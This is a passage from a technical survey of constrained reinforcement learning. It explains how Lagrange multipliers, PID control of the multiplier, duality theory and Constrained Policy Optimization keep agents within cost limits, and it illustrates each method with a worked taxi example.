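PPO discards each batch after a few rounds of adjustment. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times, which is useful when every step takes place on a real machine. Soft actor–critic (SAC) is the most common basis for constrained versions of these methods. It trains a network Q_r(s, a) to predict the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and it gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. SAC-Lagrangian adds a network Q_c(s, a) to predict the cost that follows, and moves the policy towards actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c.

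SAC can already contain a multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a version in which one multiplier keeps the policy's randomness above a set minimum and another keeps the cost below its limit. Both multipliers follow the same kind of rule. OmniSafe also offers Lagrangian versions of two other off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3.

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used the approach on Minitaur, a physical four-legged robot. A fall could damage the motors, and standing up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than an episode of walking. The limits on the body's tilt were 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees to the side. The constraint required the expected margin before the nearer limit to be at least zero at every step. Because a larger margin is better, the algorithm adds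 λ times the margin to the reward, instead of subtracting it as it would a cost, and raises λ when the margin is negative.

The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets. An earlier system had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. The constraint explains only part of this improvement, because Ha and colleagues also had the robot switch between walking directions so that it stayed inside its training area.

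Using stored experience makes λ harder to set. Ha and colleagues adjusted λ using states drawn from the replay buffer, many of which the robot had visited under earlier, clumsier policies. λ can therefore respond to tilting that no longer happens under the current policy. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses SAC-Lagrangian as a baseline, adjusts λ using the cost of actual episodes instead. It also updates the logarithm of λ, so each update changes λ proportionally and cannot make it negative.

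The same paper describes a failure caused by the cost network. Total cost in the paper's setting could only be between 0 and 100, but the network's predictions fell to about −800 and the agent's return collapsed. The policy favors actions with the lowest predicted cost, even when that prediction is impossibly low. The network learns partly from its own predictions about the policy's next actions, so the error can compound. Flooring the predictions at zero solved the problem.

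*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the tradeoff between the two families. SAC-Lagrangian needs less experience than PPO-Lagrangian, but errors in its predicted values bias what it learns. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy more steadily.

### One multiplier for each cost

With several limits, each cost gets its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian subtracts all the penalties:

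L = J_r − λ₁(J_c1 − d₁) − λ₂(J_c2 − d₂) − …

Each multiplier follows the same rule as before, using only its own cost and limit. Suppose the taxi that earns 12v also has a fuel limit, which allows a speed of up to 2.5. The collision limit holds the speed to 2, so the taxi stays under its fuel limit and the fuel multiplier falls to zero. If the fuel limit allowed only 1.5, the taxi would have 2.25 collisions, well under the limit of 4. The collision multiplier would then fall to zero, and the fuel multiplier alone would hold the speed down. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which limit will bind.

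Each multiplier needs its own limit. Ray and colleagues combined everything unsafe in a Safety Gym environment into one cost with one limit, so in the Button task a single λ penalized pressing a wrong button and hitting a moving object equally. Using a single cost makes training simpler, and OmniSafe lists tasks with several costs among those that are difficult for Lagrangian methods.

Some designers want a limit in every state instead of one on the episode total. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which is far too many to store in a list, so a second neural network computes each multiplier from the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such methods, all built on SAC. When the network was trained with the ordinary update rule, its multipliers fluctuated so severely that the policy got less reward. The paper's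 own method was much more stable. It trains the network by regression towards target values and adds a further penalty term.

### What the final multiplier means

Once λ has settled, it indicates how much return is lost for each unit by which the limit is tightened. Economists call this a shadow price. The taxi's λ settled at 3. With a limit of d collisions, its best speed is √d and it earns 12√d. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3.9 reduces its earnings from 24 to about 23.70, a loss of 0.30 for a tenth of a collision, or 3 per collision.

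The reason is short. Let π* be the best policy at the settled price λ*, with a cost exactly at the limit d. No other policy π scores higher at that price, so

J_r(π) − λ* J_c(π) ≤ J_r(π*) − λ* d

which rearranges to

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π*) − λ* (d − J_c(π)).

Any policy whose cost is one unit below the limit therefore earns at least λ* less than the best policy within the limit. The loss per unit is close to λ* for small reductions if the trade-off is smooth, and it can be greater for larger ones. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3 lowers the taxi's reward by 3.22, while loosening it to 5 raises the reward by only 2.83.

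A designer can use λ to reconsider the limit. If λ is zero, the limit isn't reducing return. If λ is large, even a slightly looser limit would allow much more reward, and the designer can ask whether that would justify the added harm. λ measures only how much reward is lost by avoiding the harm, not how bad the harm is.

Spoor and colleagues measured the trade-off between return and cost by training agents on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotting the return against the cost. The slope of the curve at a given limit is the return gained per extra unit of permitted cost. On a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. Tightening a limit of 15 would therefore reduce the robot's return much more than tightening a limit of 100 by the same amount.

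For Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the curve was steep at low costs, flatter between about 25 and 300, and then steep again. If the policies were optimal and could be mixed, as in the previous section, the slope would never increase as the limit loosened. The second steep part more likely comes from imperfect training, or from averaging over runs that varied widely.

Imperfect training can also keep the multiplier λ from being a true shadow price, which requires the policy to be the best available for that value of λ. If λ is still rising when training ends, the agent has been exceeding its limit, perhaps because no policy it can learn meets that limit. In that case λ would grow forever. Some implementations cap it, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* sets the cap at 100.

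The rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced, which Spoor and colleagues use in all their runs, also changes how to interpret λ. It multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's, so the effective penalty weight is λ times that ratio. When the policy settles with the limit binding, the two gradients balance and λ ends up near 1 however much reward the agent gives up to meet the limit, so the shadow price is given by the ratio instead.

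## Does the adjusted penalty settle at the right value?

In theory, the multiplier λ approaches the right value under fairly mild conditions, as long as the algorithm changes it slowly. The policy may still fail to settle, because at the right λ a policy that breaks the limit can score as well as one that stays within it. In practice, λ often overshoots and swings back, and the agent exceeds its limit during part of each swing.

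### When a price can replace the limit

In the game from the previous section, the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ. A training algorithm works in the opposite order. For each λ it looks for the policy with the highest Lagrangian, and it moves λ towards the value at which that highest score is smallest:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

Researchers call this the dual problem. Its value can't be lower than the best return within the limit, because any policy that meets the limit has a penalized return at least as high as its ordinary return at every λ. The difference between the two values is the duality gap.

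Take the taxi that earns 80 with 0.1 collisions on a careful day and 120 with 1.1 collisions on a reckless one, under a limit of 0.3. Its Lagrangian is

careful: 80 − λ(0.1 − 0.3) = 80 + 0.2λ

reckless: 120 − λ(1.1 − 0.3) = 120 − 0.8λ

The higher of the two scores is smallest at λ = 40, where both are 88. The best mixture, with reckless driving on 20% of days, also earns 88, so the gap is zero. If the taxi has to drive the same way every day, it can earn at most 80 within the limit. The dual value is still 88, so the gap is 8.

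In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for every constrained problem with discounted sums of bounded rewards and costs, provided that the agent may use any randomised policy and at least one policy satisfies every limit with some margin.

The proof uses the curve of the highest return available at each possible limit. The gap is zero if this curve never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. Every policy spends a certain share of its (discounted) time in each state taking each action, and its return and cost are averages weighted by those shares. For any two policies, some randomised policy has exactly the average of their shares, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs. This keeps the curve from dipping below any such line. The result is not obvious, because averaging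 two policies' action probabilities in each state doesn't generally average their returns.

Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit, keeps the shadow price finite. The taxi that chooses its speed earns 12√d under a limit of d collisions, so its shadow price is 6/√d, which is 3 at a limit of 4 and 60 at a limit of 0.01. At a limit of zero, no finite penalty is high enough, because a taxi charged λ per collision drives at speed 6/λ and still has some collisions. A limit of exactly zero on a cost that is never negative always fails Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover an outright ban.

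The amount of room also puts a ceiling on λ. If a policy π is strictly within the limit, the inequality at the end of the previous section gives

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π)) / (d − J_c(π)).

Parking earns nothing and causes no collisions, so the ceiling for the speed-choosing taxi is 24/4 = 6, and the true value is 3. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of ceiling to decide where an algorithm can safely cap λ.

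The gap can reappear when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two values. The gap is positive when the two values differ and zero when they are equal.

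### What a neural network changes

A network can represent only some of the randomised policies that the theorem needs. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number ε. For every policy there must be a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ε in total, in every state. If reward and cost are at most 1 per step and there is one limit, the dual value falls short of the best return by at most

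(1 + λ) ε / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is the right multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With λ = 3, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 4, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. The division by 1 − γ reflects the way small errors in single actions build up over a long episode.

Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in use don't qualify for this result, which suggests that a large enough network loses almost nothing. In those policies, the network usually outputs only the centre of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its width. A bell curve can't favour steering both left and right of a pillar without also giving some probability to driving straight into it, and adding neurons doesn't help.

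They also assume that for every λ, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose score is within some δ of the score of the best policy the network can represent. RCPO's poor result on Walker2d suggests that δ may be large.

Under these assumptions, the number of λ updates needed to reach an accuracy a is at most

(λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηa),

where λ₀ is the starting value. With λ₀ = 2, λ* = 3, η = 0.1 and a = 0.1, that is 50 updates. An error of δ remains on top of a, as does another that is proportional to η, so a smaller step size gives a more accurate result but takes longer. The theorem bounds the error in the dual value. It doesn't bound how far the current policy exceeds its limit.

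Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a grid where an agent must cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the exact best route at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step at each λ, the gap shrank more slowly and only got close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. With policies that treated blocks of neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful route.

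### Why proofs need a slow multiplier

The theorem applies to an algorithm that finishes training the policy at one λ before moving to the next. For a large network, that could require a full training run for every change in λ, so practical algorithms alternate small updates to the policy and to λ. Their convergence proofs, including Tessler and colleagues' proof for RCPO, require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. The policy has then almost fully adapted to the current λ before each change, so the algorithm behaves much like one that finishes training at each λ.

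With a slower multiplier, the agent breaks its limit for longer. In the speed example, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the number of collisions in excess of the limit from 10 to 1,000. Stooke and colleagues also object that, with a slow multiplier, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The slow multiplier that the proof relies on therefore makes training more dangerous, unless all of it takes place in a simulator.

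### A safe average and an unsafe last policy

Many of the proofs show only that the policies meet the limit on average over all the updates. The reason takes two lines. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost (exactly that much, unless the floor at zero intervenes). Adding up K updates gives

average excess ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows. The argument does not require any single policy to be within the limit.

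The taxi with two ways of driving shows what can happen. With η = 5 and λ starting at 39.5, the updates are:

| λ | Driving | Collisions | Excess over 0.3 | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5 | Reckless | 1.1 | 0.8 | 43.5 |
| 43.5 | Careful | 0.1 | −0.2 | 42.5 |
| 42.5 | Careful | 0.1 | −0.2 | 41.5 |
| 41.5 | Careful | 0.1 | −0.2 | 40.5 |
| 40.5 | Careful | 0.1 | −0.2 | 39.5 |

The cycle then repeats. Over five updates the taxi averages 0.3 collisions and earns 88, which matches the theory exactly. But a designer who stops training at a random update has a one in five chance of deploying a reckless taxi. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 40 but doesn't stop the alternation.

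A designer could store every policy from training and draw one at random for each deployment. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that this takes a lot of memory, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the drawn policy may violate it badly.

### Keeping the multiplier in use after training

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept the switching and make it part of the agent. In their example, a robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

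Choosing between the two allowed moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no multipliers lead a learning algorithm to this policy. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If the larger one is above 1, the robot stays in the corresponding region for good. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. So even with a duality gap of zero, the right multipliers don't single out the solution, just as a fine of 40 didn't in the taxi example.

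Their method gives the policy the multipliers λ as extra inputs. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains the policy to behave as well as possible for each, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method. After deployment, the robot keeps measuring how well it meets its requirements and updating λ. In the example, λ records how far the robot has fallen behind on each region. Once the deficit for a region is large enough, the policy switches to sending the robot there.

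If the requirements can all be met with room to spare, rewards are bounded and measurements are unbiased, the robot meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. In a larger test, a robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

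For the taxi, λ would replace the calendar in the earlier example, and the designer wouldn't need to know in advance how many days should be reckless. But the guarantee covers only long-run averages, and λ starts at zero after deployment, so with η = 5 the taxi would drive recklessly for about ten days before λ reached 40. The system also needs a reliable count of collisions for as long as it operates.

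A related design gives the policy a running total of the cost instead of the multiplier. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the allowance runs out, to keep practically every run within the allowance. The 2026 method instead adjusts the reward by a bounded amount, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the total violation.

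### Making the last policy converge

The alternative is to break the tie. Suppose the taxi gets a small bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of its choice between careful and reckless driving. Its preferred share of reckless days is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − 40)).

With the bonus, the agent drives recklessly on 80% of days at λ = 38.6, on 50% at λ = 40, and on 20% at λ = 41.4. Without the bonus, the share jumped from 100% to zero at λ = 40. Because the share now changes gradually, one λ produces the right mixture, and the algorithm can find it by the usual rule if the steps are small enough.

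*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses such a bonus in one of its two methods, and also shrinks λ slightly at every update. The second method uses optimistic gradients, which update the policy and λ by predicting each one's next change from its last. The paper proves that with either method the final policy approaches the best policy within the limit, even though λ and the policy change at comparable speeds. The proofs cover problems with one constraint, and Müller and colleagues extended the first method to several.

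Shrinking λ leaves the collision rate above its limit. If each update removes a fraction ημ of λ, λ stops changing only when the excess equals μλ. With μ = 0.001 and λ near 41, the taxi would settle at about 0.34 collisions a day instead of 0.3. The proofs reduce this error by using smaller extra terms as the required accuracy rises, which requires more updates.

The weakness of the published guarantees has been the large number of updates they require. Lu and colleagues compare them by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reduce the error to ε. For Müller and colleagues' method, the bound grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies the work by about 1,000. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of 1/ε^3.5 for a method with one policy update per λ update, if the algorithm first trains an accurate starting policy. Halving the error then multiplies the work by about 11. With two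 policy updates per λ update, the exponent falls to 2.75, and it approaches 2 as more policy updates are added. They also drop the common assumption that an episode can start in any state. Their results cover policies stored as tables and a simple class of policies built on fixed features, but not the deep networks that PPO-Lagrangian trains.

A converging last policy still leaves the violations on the way there. Theorists measure these by regret, the total shortfall over a run of K episodes. Weak regret adds up every excess, positive or negative. Strong regret counts only the positive ones:

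weak: Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

strong: Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

In the cycle above, one reckless day contributes 0.8 and four careful days contribute −0.2 each. After 1,000 days, the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 160. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously the next time does not make up for driving a car into a wall.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave an early guarantee for strong regret. Its algorithm begins with a phase that uses only a strictly safe policy. Müller and colleagues consider that approach too computationally demanding, and proved a guarantee for an algorithm that updates the policy and λ at the same time. This algorithm's strong regret, which doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode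 approaches zero. Their result covers problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length.

### Overshoot when the steps are too large

The multiplier can also oscillate when every λ has a single best policy. With η = 0.1, the taxi that earns 12v and has v² collisions under a limit of 4 approached λ = 3 smoothly. With η = 0.5, λ goes from 2 to 4.5, then 3.39, 2.96 and 3.02. At λ = 4.5, far above the target, the taxi slows to a speed of 1.33 and earns a third less than it could within the limit.

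Near λ = 3, raising λ by a small amount reduces collisions by 8/3 times that amount. Each update therefore multiplies the distance from 3 by

1 − 8η/3.

At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.73, and λ approaches the right value from one side. At η = 0.5 it is −0.33, so λ overshoots at every update but gets closer. Above η = 0.75 the factor is below −1, and small errors grow. With η = 0.8, λ goes from 2 to 6, 3.6, 2.62 and 3.61, then alternates between about 2.62 and 3.62. The taxi has 5.25 collisions one day and 2.75 the next. The average is exactly 4, so the weak regret stops growing even though the taxi exceeds its limit every other day.

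A designer can't look up the threshold of 0.75 because it depends on the trade-off between reward and cost. Doubling the reward raises the threshold to 1.5. Halving it lowers the threshold to 0.375, and a step size of 0.5 that used to work no longer does.

### Overshoot when the policy lags behind

So far the taxi has moved to its best speed as soon as λ changed, but a network needs many updates to respond. Suppose η is 0.1, which caused no overshoot before, but the taxi moves only a tenth of the way to its best speed after each update. Starting from λ = 2 and a speed of 3, the taxi exceeds its limit of 4 collisions for 11 updates in a row, and λ rises to 4.7 in that time. The high penalty then drives collisions down to 2.6, λ falls to 2.57, and collisions rise above the limit again, to about 4.5.

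The first overshoot totals 27 collisions above the limit, compared with 10 for the taxi that responds at once. The total must be larger for λ to reach 4.7 instead of stopping at 3.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this delay when they trained a policy and its multipliers together on their three-state robot problem. One multiplier passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 short training runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger than under their own method, which uses a policy already trained for each value of λ.

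### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues traced the swings to a familiar problem in control engineering. A thermostat that uses integral control sets the heating according to the sum of all past temperature errors. It overshoots because that sum is still large when the room reaches the right temperature. The usual λ update sums excess cost in the same way, so λ peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, as it did at 4.7 for the taxi.

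The standard remedy adds two more terms to the sum. One is proportional to the current error and the other to how fast the error is changing, which gives the name PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. At each iteration the algorithm measures the cost J_c and computes

```
Δ ← J_c − d                          current excess
I ← max(0, I + Δ)                    running sum of the excess
D ← max(0, J_c − previous J_c)       latest increase in cost
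λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)
```

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the usual update with step size K_I. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, and it shrinks as the excess shrinks. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and the max prevents it from lowering λ when the cost is falling. The integral term is necessary because the other two are zero once the cost settles at the limit, and λ must still stay at the value the limit requires.

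Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 to the slow taxi, with K_I = 0.1 as before, gives:

| | Usual update | With K_P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total collisions above the limit in the first overshoot | 27 | 19 |
| Lowest daily collisions afterwards | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Next daily peak | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Stooke and colleagues explain the effect with an equation for a weight on a spring. Let x be a single policy parameter, f(x) the negative of the return, and g(x) the excess cost. Training moves x downhill on f + λg, and the new rule moves λ according to both g and its rate of change:

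ẋ = −f′ − λg′

λ̇ = αg + βġ

A dot stands for a rate of change over training, α is the strength of integral control and β that of proportional control. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

ẍ + (f″ + λg″ + βg′²) ẋ + αgg′ = 0.

The last term pulls the policy towards the limit like a spring, and the bracket acts as friction. Proportional control adds βg′² to the bracket. This can't be negative, so it can only damp the motion, and it doesn't move the resting point. The first part of the bracket depends on the curvature of the problem. For the taxi that picks a share of reckless days, return and cost both change linearly with that share, so the curvature is zero and the usual update has no friction. In this derivation, the limit is an exact target and training is a smooth process. Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

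They added the rule to PPO and trained on Safety Gym. The usual update led to oscillation, or to overshoot with slow settling, in most environments. In one test, the four-legged Doggo robot pressed buttons under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost oscillated with K_I = 0.01 alone and steadied when they added K_P = 1. At the limit of 200, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

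They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, averaging four runs per setting. They measured violations by summing the excess over the limit across all iterations, without letting iterations under the limit offset it. This total is the strong regret used in the theory. Proportional control reduced it in all four environments whenever K_I was below 0.1. In Doggo's navigation task with dense clutter and a limit of 50, proportional control achieved high returns with smaller total violations than the usual update produced at those returns under any setting.

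In the experiments, raising K_I made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, which seems to contradict the taxi example. This is probably because the network responds slowly, so a fast multiplier curbs a rising cost early. But λ itself became unstable. With K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, so the agent had little chance to learn steadily from reward, and its returns fell. Proportional control with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight nearly steady and the returns high.

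With PID control, the designer must choose three gains, and the right choice for each depends on the scale of the reward. In the reward-scaling test from the previous section, multiplying the rewards by 10 without rescaling the gradients had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, and λ had still not settled when training ended.

All these results come from the inventors of the method. A later section covers an independent comparison by Spoor and colleagues.

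### Later remedies

Researchers have continued to propose ways of steadying λ, and the evidence for the ones below likewise comes only from each method's own authors.

Since the largest stable step depends on the problem and on λ itself, one idea is to adjust the learning rates during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method that does this. The paper itself proposes using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it from measurements and cancels it. In a constrained agent, the disturbance includes the tendency of cost to rise as the agent gets better at earning reward.

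The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. With C for the measured cost, the multiplier is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(C − r) + (k_d + ω)(Ċ − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(C − r) − r̈,

where k_p, k_d and ω are constants and ω sets how quickly the estimate of the disturbance adapts. If r stays at d, this is PID control with K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_D = k_d + ω and K_I = ωk_p. What the method adds to PID is therefore mostly the moving target and a rule for choosing the gains. The rule gives a minimum ω for stability, but the minimum depends on how strongly and how fast the disturbance can vary, which a designer would have to estimate.

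On OmniSafe's benchmark tasks, Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost, with competitive reward. The first two figures are directly relevant to oscillation. The lower average cost is less clearly an improvement, because an agent well below its limit may be giving up reward it could have earned within the limit. The moving target also allows violations early in training by design. For example, a taxi that starts with 9 collisions under a limit of 4 would at first have a target of 9.

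Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, change both the policy and the penalty. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it over several steps, so it can favour passing a pillar on either side without favouring the middle. This addresses Paternain and colleagues' caveat about bell-curve policies. But the Lagrangian steers each refinement step, so errors in the cost network or swings in λ directly distort the actions.

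To steady it, they use an augmented Lagrangian, a classical tool that replaces the penalty λ(Q_c − d) on an action with predicted cost Q_c by

( max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d))² − λ² ) / (2ρ).

The penalty for one more unit of cost is then λ + ρ(Q_c − d), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it is 3 at the limit, 3.5 one unit above and 2.5 one unit below. The penalty responds immediately to the current excess, much as under proportional control. Stooke and colleagues had considered the same kind of penalty and found that it adds the same friction as proportional control, plus another term that can counteract that friction.

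Cheng and colleagues argue that the change preserves the best policy, but this is doubtful where that policy has to mix. For the two-way taxi at λ = 40, the new penalty lowers the score of a reckless day by 0.32ρ and that of a careful day by only 0.02ρ. This breaks the tie, so the taxi drives carefully every day, which is safe but earns 80 instead of 88. Cheng and colleagues report competitive returns in their experiments, with consistently fewer violations than earlier methods.

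Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, say that once the agent gets within its limit, λ begins to fall, reward dominates the policy update again, and the agent drifts back out. Their method adds a second pull towards safety. When the cost network predicts that an action will exceed the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action. It picks the one that best balances keeping the change small with keeping the predicted excess low, and trains the policy towards the changed action. This pull has its own multiplier, which the algorithm keeps when the agent is back within the limit, so the pull returns at once if the policy drifts out. The corrections apply only during training updates and never change the action the robot takes.

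The method works with off-policy algorithms such as SAC-Lagrangian, which depend heavily on a learned cost network. To reduce the effect of the network's errors, the algorithm subtracts the difference between the network's average prediction and the average cost of recent episodes. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and lengths of time. They report substantially fewer violations, smaller swings in cost, and competitive or better returns on several robot benchmarks.

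## Which algorithms enforce the limit by other means?

The Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier λ in response to past violations. Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new weight on cost at every update, without using past violations. Some other algorithms set the weight according to how far the cost is below the limit, while others use no weight and switch between increasing reward and reducing cost.

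### A new price at every update

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO searches for the policy change that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.

The algorithm has data only from the current policy, π_k. To predict the cost of a slightly different policy π, it takes the states that π_k visited and estimates how much extra cost π's actions would lead to from there:

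J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A_c is the cost advantage, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the states π_k visits and the actions π would take. The formula would be exact if it averaged over the states π visits. But changing the policy also changes those states, as when a robot drives faster and ends up in different places, so the formula becomes less accurate the more π differs from π_k. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region, where the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ.

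Finding the best policy in this region is still hard for a neural network, so CPO approximates the predicted return and cost by straight lines. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g_r and g_c the directions in which return and cost rise fastest, and H a matrix that converts a change in parameters into a change in action probabilities. The problem becomes

maximise g_r · x

subject to J_c(π_k) + g_c · x ≤ d and ½ x · Hx ≤ δ.

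When some step satisfies both conditions with room to spare, the best one has the form

x = H⁻¹(g_r − λg_c) / τ,

where λ is the price of cost, as before, and τ sets the length of the step. Even if the network has thousands of parameters, the algorithm has to find only these two numbers, and with a single limit there is a formula for them. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so CPO approximates the effect of H⁻¹ by an iterative method instead of inverting the matrix.

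The taxi that earns 12v and has v² collisions at speed v, with a limit of 4 collisions, shows how the penalty per collision behaves. Suppose the taxi starts at a speed of 1.5 and the trust region lets its speed change by at most 0.3 per update.

| Speed | Collisions | Largest change the predicted limit allows | Change made | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 3.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 3.33 |
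| 2.01 | 4.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 2.98 |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The multiplier on the limit is zero while the limit is out of reach, then jumps close to its final value of 3 as soon as the limit matters. The taxi goes slightly over the limit once, because the straight-line approximation underestimates a curve that bends upwards.

Before accepting a step, CPO runs a line search. It recalculates the predicted cost and KL divergence for the new network and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check needs no new episodes, but it therefore cannot detect harm in states that only the new policy would visit.

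Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region would bring the predicted cost back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most:

x = −√(2δ / (g_c · H⁻¹g_c)) H⁻¹g_c

A taxi that starts at a speed of 3 needs three of these recovery steps, which slow it to 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1, before an ordinary update brings it almost exactly to 2. By then it has had about 10.5 more collisions than its limit allows, roughly the same excess as the Lagrangian taxi that started at the same speed. From a bad start, the size of the trust region matters more than how the algorithm sets the penalty.

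### What CPO guarantees

If CPO solved each update exactly, before the straight-line approximation, the cost of the next policy would satisfy

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

The quantity ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage in any state. The extra term covers the error from using the states the old policy visits. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because small changes in action probabilities build up into larger changes in which states the agent visits, and the other arises because the resulting errors in cost add up over an episode.

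The bound adds a term to d rather than to the last policy's cost, so the permitted excess doesn't grow from one update to the next. But the bound is very loose. With the values used in the paper's experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the added term is about 5,600ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 200. With a limit of 10, once ε passes 0.034, the bound is above 200 and so excludes no policy.

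The proof also assumes exact averages instead of estimates from a batch, and that some step in the trust region meets the predicted limit. The second assumption holds whenever the current policy is feasible, because leaving the policy unchanged is an allowed step. The guarantee does not cover recovery steps.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit by adding to the predicted cost a margin that grows with the size of the policy change. They judged its steps too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. In most of their experiments, they added the predicted risk to the cost as a margin, as described earlier for Ant-Circle. This almost entirely offset CPO's approximation errors, though the policies nearly met the limit without it.

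### CPO against an adjusted penalty

The paper compares CPO with a method that makes the same kind of trust-region update but adjusts λ by the usual rule. The tests included Ant-Circle and the same task with a point robot and a simple humanoid. In a separate task, the point robot and the Ant had to gather apples while avoiding bombs.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest. With the usual rule, the agents mostly ended within the limit but exceeded it at times during training. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update. The penalty needed to restrain it then rose faster than the rule increased λ, and the cost spiked. In the Point environments, starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the return.

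The CPO experiments are good evidence that a freshly computed penalty weight reacts faster than a slowly adjusted multiplier. They are weaker evidence about well-tuned Lagrangian methods, because they used only two step sizes for λ and predate PID control by three years. CPO later exceeded its limits on Safety Gym, as the next section describes.

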